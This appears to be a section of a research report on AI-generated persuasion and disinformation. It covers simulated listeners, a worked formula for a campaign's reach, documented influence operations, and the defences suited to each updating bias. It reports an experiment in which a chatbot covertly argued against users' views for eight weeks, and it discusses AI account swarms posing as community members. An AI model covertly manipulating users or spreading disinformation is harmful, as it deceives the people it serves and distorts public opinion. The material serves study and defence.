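Since the full experiment might need thousands of people, researchers may be tempted to simulate them. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) compared simulated listeners with real ones. They asked people how far they agreed with a claim after every message in a conversation with GPT-5. In the 84 conversations they sorted by pattern, 44 people moved by only about 4 points on average, and the other 40 moved by about 44. The second group shifted early and then drifted part of the way back. How far people moved clearly varied widely, but the two groups may not be distinct types of person, because the sorting method can also divide a smooth range into groups.

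One simulated listener was an ordinary language model told to play the part. Another was a Bayesian network, which stores a probability for the claim and for several related beliefs and updates them by a fixed rule. A language model interpreted the messages for the network and wrote its replies. A judge scored each conversation out of 100 for how human it looked. The Bayesian network scored 81, real people 80 and plain language models 64.

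However, the judge was a language model, and it scored only 50 conversations of each kind. When Moore and colleagues compared the simulators' beliefs with those of real people who had started from similar positions, the average error was 14.3 points for the Bayesian network and 14.5 for the plain language model. How convincing a simulator's conversations are is apparently a poor guide to how accurately it predicts people's beliefs.

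Moore and colleagues also ran a simpler check, which exposed a serious fault in the plain language models. They had a persuader only repeat that the claim was true, or that it was false, and this moved the language models more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one case, a simulated listener's belief went from 3% to 92%. The Bayesian network moved less for the repetition than for the arguments, as we would expect of people. The choice of simulator also changed which AI persuader looked best. Against one version of the language-model listener, repetition beat every leading model tested.

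Language models are also poor at judging which arguments change particular people's minds. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on 3,016 pairs of replies from r/ChangeMyView. In each pair, one reply had changed the original poster's mind and the other had not. The models played the poster and judged each reply separately. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.079 and 0.178. One person's reaction is hard to predict, so another human might not have done very well either.

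The models also erred in different directions. GLM-4.7 mostly rejected arguments that had worked on people, so a researcher who used it would underestimate how easily people change their minds. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite mostly accepted arguments that had failed, which would lead to an overestimate. Averaging the models would not necessarily help, because they agreed with each other much more than with people. For example, replies that stayed close to the wording of the original post worked better on the models, while people responded better to new material.

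Even a more lifelike simulator could not show whether an updating bias changes the effect of an article if its designers chose how it updates. If they set β to 0.5, underinference will weaken the article's effect because they programmed it to. Such simulations can help researchers plan the experiment by showing how many people they would need if a bias had a given strength, but researchers need human participants to find out whether the bias has that strength when people read an article.

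## How to estimate the reach of generated disinformation

Researchers who run persuasion experiments pay participants to read a message or talk to a chatbot. A disinformation campaign has to find its own audience. The number of people it changes is therefore a product of several terms:

people changed = people exposed × share who pay attention × share of those whom the message changes × share of changes that last

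Onward sharing adds to the first term. If every 100 people who see a story pass it on to 20 more, those 20 pass it on to 4, and the total number of readers settles at 125. If every 100 passed it on to 100 or more, the story would keep spreading until it ran out of new readers.

An updating bias acts mainly on the last two terms, and it has no effect on people who never read the story.

### A worked example

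Suppose a campaign shows a false article to 100,000 people, sharing raises that to 125,000, and one in ten of them reads it. These figures are invented. We can use 40% as the share of changes that last, because in the 2025 British study Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. An article's effect might fade faster or slower.

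To estimate how many readers change sides, suppose their beliefs in the claim are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and each acts on the claim once she thinks it more likely true than false. The article seems to have a likelihood ratio of 1.3, which would move a Bayesian from 50% to 56.5%, about the same shift as the written messages produced in the British study. Bayesians who started between 43.5% and 50%, or 6.5 of every 100 readers, would move past 50%. The campaign would therefore get about 330 people to change sides for at least a month (125,000 × 0.1 × 0.065 × 0.4).

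A reader who follows Grether's model crosses 50% belief if her prior odds are above (1/1.3)^(β/α), so the two weights affect this threshold only through their ratio.

| Reader | Changed per 100 readers | Still changed after a month |
|---|---|---|
| Never updates | 0 | 0 |
| Benjamin's averages for evidence seen all at once (α = 0.60, β = 0.20) | 2.2 | 110 |
| Underinference (β = 0.5) | 3.3 | 160 |
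| Bayesian | 6.5 | 330 |
| Base-rate neglect (α = 0.5) | 12.8 | 640 |
| Nearly ignores the base rate (α = 0.14, β = 1.06) | 38 | 1,900 |
| Believes anything | 50 | 2,500 |

Theory alone allows any answer from 0 to 2,500 people, but measurements narrow the range considerably. All three pairs of averages in Benjamin's review give between 110 and 290 people, fewer than for a Bayesian audience. The sixth row uses the weights of the more credulous half of Llorente-Saguer and colleagues' participants, so an audience made up only of such people would be unusual.

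The last column probably overstates the effect of base-rate neglect because it assumes that changes fade equally fast in every row. Base-rate neglect doubles the immediate change but also makes it fade faster. At α = 0.88, about 41% of the article's influence on a reader's log odds remains after seven later messages on the subject, while at α = 0.5 only 25% remains after two.

Exposure varies far more. OpenAI (2025) published audience figures for Stop News, a Russian operation whose videos featured an AI newsreader. Its most viewed TikTok video had 63,300 views, more than 700 times the 87 views of its least viewed. By comparison, going from underinference to base-rate neglect in the table multiplies the answer by only four. View counts already include views that came from sharing, so we can leave out the sharing step. At the Bayesian rate, the most viewed video would have changed about 165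 people for a month, and the least viewed probably nobody.

Updating bias matters more once exposure is known. If a fabricated story has already appeared in a newspaper with a known readership, a factor of four from updating bias may be one of the largest uncertainties left. Readers' starting beliefs can matter even more. If every reader had initially given the claim a 5% chance, this article would have raised no one's belief above 50%, except that of a reader who believes anything.

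An effect measured on real people already includes their updating biases, so adjusting it for those biases would count them twice. An analyst should adjust it only if the campaign's audience is more or less biased than the participants were, or if the campaign's claim is much less plausible than the claims the participants saw. Disinformation often meets the second condition, since the conspiracy experiments with AI admitted only people who were unsure whether the conspiracy was true.

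### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued covertly

Whether a persuasive conversation takes place at all can matter a great deal, as an experiment from November 2026 shows. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, but then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

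Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were equivalent to 1 percentage point for the covert persuasion and 21 for the open conversation.

The smaller effect is close to what chance could produce. If the three groups were equal in size, any two would typically differ by 0.03 to 0.04 standard deviations by chance alone, before any adjustment for participants' earlier answers.

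Kalla explains the gap by noting that chatbots cannot force users into an openly persuasive conversation. Researchers supply that conversation in a survey experiment, but elsewhere users have to bring up the subject themselves, so such experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies.

Updating biases do not explain the gap between the groups well. Random assignment should have given the groups similar biases, so a bias could produce the gap only if it affected how people respond to scattered remarks differently from how they respond to one long conversation. Underinference, the tendency to update too little on evidence, is worse when people receive a lot of evidence at once, so it should have made the gap smaller.

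Base-rate neglect or ordinary forgetting could explain part of the difference, because the covert arguments had up to eight weeks to fade and the open conversation came at the end. If the covert arguments were a month old on average and had kept 40% of their effect, they would have shifted attitudes by about 0.085 standard deviations without fading. That is still less than a quarter of the open conversation's 0.36.

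Low exposure alone could explain the gap between the two averages. If only one participant in eleven had discussed the policy with the covert chatbot, and those participants had been persuaded as much as people in the open conversation were, the average effect would have been about 0.033. But the covert arguments may also have been weaker, since a chatbot that has to hide its purpose can't present 30 facts in favour of one side. We can't tell from the two averages how much each explanation contributed.

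The result also concerns an economic policy people already had views on. A false report that a polling station has closed is different, because a voter may have no earlier opinion about it and needs to believe it only once for it to have an effect.

### What documented campaigns reached

Most of the recent campaigns that AI companies have described in detail reached few people. OpenAI rates them on the six-category Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution. Category One covers activity on one platform that does not spread beyond the campaign's own accounts, and Category Six covers campaigns that provoke a policy response or a call for violence.

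OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns that probably came from China. The first generated comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI found no evidence that this campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. The second criticised US tariffs and technology policy, and most of its posts got little or no visible engagement. OpenAI put this second campaign in Category One.

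A Russian campaign did somewhat better. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts whose "sovereignty index" favoured Russia. Typical posts got few views, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category Three, which requires activity on several platforms and some signs of a real audience. The promotional posts were AI-generated, but 34 of the 36 institute articles that OpenAI checked were plagiarised from elsewhere on the internet.

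OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI thought the popularity of the accounts that posted them was a more likely cause, so the text seems to have had little to do with which posts spread.

This also helps to explain why campaigns try to reach audiences that others have already built. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation in Latin America and the Iranian one that invented reporters. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category Five, the highest rating it had given any operation it disrupted. Bot Mutiny also says that almost 100 Iranian articles were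 placed, but Ahmed gave that as the number attempted.

The Russian operation is weaker evidence about AI-written persuasion than its rating suggests. Its operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign content. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of the material published by the operation's fake research centre appeared to be original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians. However, the operators also used ChatGPT to help forge leaked documents, and one convincing forgery can do more harm than many ignored comments.

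In *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Morgan Wack and colleagues compared articles from DC Weekly, a Russian-linked news site, before and after it began to use generative AI. AI let the site publish more articles on a wider range of subjects, and survey participants found the newer articles about as persuasive as the older ones. Publishing more increases the site's reach only if more people read its articles.

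In the 2026 US midterms, much of the visible AI content came from domestic campaigns. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million by October, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. Many AI-generated advertisements are not disinformation, but one showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11".

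NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026) relays a New York Times report that Russia had launched new operations that included AI-generated disinformation. But Bloomberg's *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reports that it was unclear whether foreign operatives were using AI to plan large-scale campaigns against the midterms, as they had done elsewhere.

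None of these figures measures changed beliefs. The Stop News videos on YouTube had about 255,000 views in total, but one person may account for several views, and some viewers may have left after a few seconds. Its TikTok videos averaged 105 likes, but the people who liked them may have already agreed with them. Comments can come from the campaign's own accounts or from people saying the story is false. To find out whether a campaign changed anyone's mind, researchers would need to know what its audience believed beforehand and what similar people who never saw it came to believe.

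### The dispute over real-world impact

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the large persuasive effects measured in experiments have left no trace in elections or on social media. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it.

There is strong evidence that few people will choose to talk about politics with an AI system. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese account of a feature in *Science*, describes a test in which Yale researchers placed Facebook advertisements offering people a dollar to do so. Of the 8,000 people shown the offer, 73 (about 0.9%) exchanged at least two messages with the system.

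Campaigns that sent voters AI-written texts had similar trouble. Tadepalli cites one that got replies from only 1.7% of the voters it contacted, and only 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is about three voters in every thousand at most. (Some of these campaigns mainly wanted to hear from voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), so a low reply rate is not always failed persuasion.)

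A more persuasive format can change fewer minds if fewer people engage with it. For example, if a conversation were twice as likely as an article to change a person's mind, but only a tenth as many people took part in it as read the article, it would change a fifth as many minds.

AI's cost advantage is also modest, even though the technology makes writing almost free. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. At those rates, a million dollars would win over between 13,000 and 21,000 voters with AI, instead of 10,000.

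Some of Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli reasons that if the advertisements had changed many minds, Republicans would have gained late and outperformed the polls. This is evidence against a large late swing, but a four-point polling error could easily hide a one-point gain, and October's polls would already have included anyone the advertisements persuaded in September.

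Tadepalli also relies on OpenAI's first report on influence operations, from 2024, in which no operation rated above Category Two. That finding has been out of date since the Category Five rating of October 2026, even if AI-written text was a small part of that operation.

People who expect more harm make several arguments, which concern different terms in the chain. One is about coordinated AI accounts. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, Daniel Schroeder and colleagues warn that groups of AI agents could infiltrate online communities and make a fringe opinion look like a consensus. An updating bias could matter most here, because readers prone to correlation neglect would treat the coordinated posts as independent evidence. If they treated five posts this way, each with an apparent ratio of 1.3, the number of people changed would rise from 6.5 to 29 per 100.

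That calculation assumes that she reads all five. If people read one post in ten, only about 8% of those who had five posts in their feeds would read two or more. The accounts also need an audience. OpenAI found that one group of the fake accounts linked to the Chinese tariff campaign had few or no followers. Accounts that spent months becoming trusted members of a community would be more dangerous, because people would be more likely to see their posts, read them and find them credible. The covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView shows that AI-run accounts can at least take part in such a community for months.

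A second argument is that people increasingly ask chatbots about politics. Xinhua cites a survey in which one voter in five planned to use AI to look into a race, and twice as many had already received election information from an AI search summary. Chatbots avoid the attention problem that Simon and Tadepalli describe, because people who ask a question usually read the answer. In the worked example without onward sharing, a false claim in an article persuades 260 of the 100,000 people who see it. If the same claim appeared in chatbot answers to 100,000 people, and they found it equally convincing, it would persuade 2,600.

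They might not, since only 1% of people in that survey considered AI their most credible source. Kalla's experiment is another reason for caution, because its covert chatbot achieved very little in eight weeks of access to users. But that experiment involved a policy that rarely comes up in conversation, whereas many voters look up a candidate in the same week. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the fake video about James Talarico appeared the day after early voting began in Texas, so AI tools repeated its claims when voters were most likely to ask.

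Outside researchers may find it hard to detect slant in a chatbot's answers because two people can get different answers to the same question. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Center for Information Technology Policy, 2026), 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked their own accounts the same election questions just before the midterms, with the chatbot's memory on and off. Most audits use fresh accounts or otherwise ignore what a chatbot remembers about its user, so they would miss a slant that appears only for some people.

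The pessimists' last argument is that current measures would miss real effects, and the worked example gives this some support. In that example, 330 people out of 125,000 is about a quarter of a percentage point. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so no ordinary poll would detect the change, though such a change could decide a very close local race.

The threat reports also leave out campaigns that avoid American companies or that nobody catches. OpenAI can see only what people do with its own models, and it has reported that China's strategy for covert operations emphasises Chinese open-weight models, which operators can run on their own computers.

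This does not make large hidden effects likely. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan, whom Huxiu cites, points out that people have had similar fears about every new communication technology, and many were exaggerated. The sociologist Robb Willer thinks human persuasion may already be close to its limit, which would restrict how much a message can persuade people but not how many people see it. On present evidence, Simon and Tadepalli are probably right about unsolicited messages from strangers. Their argument is much weaker when a campaign gets its claims into a source people already consult.

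### Which defences fit which bias

Limiting the spread of a false story reduces its effect whatever biases its readers have, because halving exposure halves the number of people whose beliefs it changes. This depends on someone noticing the campaign early. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* that cooperation between the US federal government, the states and industry weakened before the midterms, which probably slowed both detection and rebuttal.

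Prompt rebuttal works well with an audience that neglects its earlier beliefs, because a single rebuttal can then undo many false messages. Costello and colleagues did not test whether this bias explained why their corrections worked so well. If it did, the effect of corrections will fade too, and fact-checkers will have to repeat them for as long as the false story circulates. A rebuttal also can't change an early vote that someone has already cast.

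Underinference makes both a false story and its correction less persuasive. Fact-checkers can partly compensate by giving their evidence in several short pieces instead of one large bundle.

The remedy for correlation neglect is to show people that messages have a common origin. Enke and Zimmermann found that people's beliefs changed a great deal when experimenters drew their attention to the overlap between signals and to the independent information the signals contained. Most participants could do the necessary arithmetic but had approached the problem wrongly. A platform could group posts that trace back to one article, and a chatbot could name the source of any claim it repeats.

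Readers who overrate a fluent article need a warning about the evidence instead. The more a warning lowers the apparent likelihood ratio, the more it could help. In the worked example, reducing the ratio from 1.3 to 1.1 would cut the number of people changed from 6.5 to 2.4 per 100, a larger reduction than underinference at β = 0.5 provides. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning that people read before an AI system tried to change their views, and found that it helped. By contrast, Barron and Fries's attempts to protect investors were unsuccessful.

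Stating base rates is the natural defence against base-rate neglect, but it is the defence least tested on disinformation. For example, readers might see a label that reads "Of the last 100 anonymous allegations made in the final week of a campaign, 20 turned out to be true." The count could mislead readers if its compiler chose the wrong cases for comparison, and it would make them doubt true allegations as well as false ones.

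Researchers could test such labels the way Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested prebunking, which warns people about false claims before they meet them. In their experiment, US registered voters received AI-written prebunking, as articles or chatbot conversations, around the 2024 election. The first wave had 5,432 participants, and the second, after the vote, had 4,385. In a similar experiment, researchers could give some voters a base rate and others an ordinary warning, then check after the election which group believed fewer false claims and whether either group also rejected more true ones.
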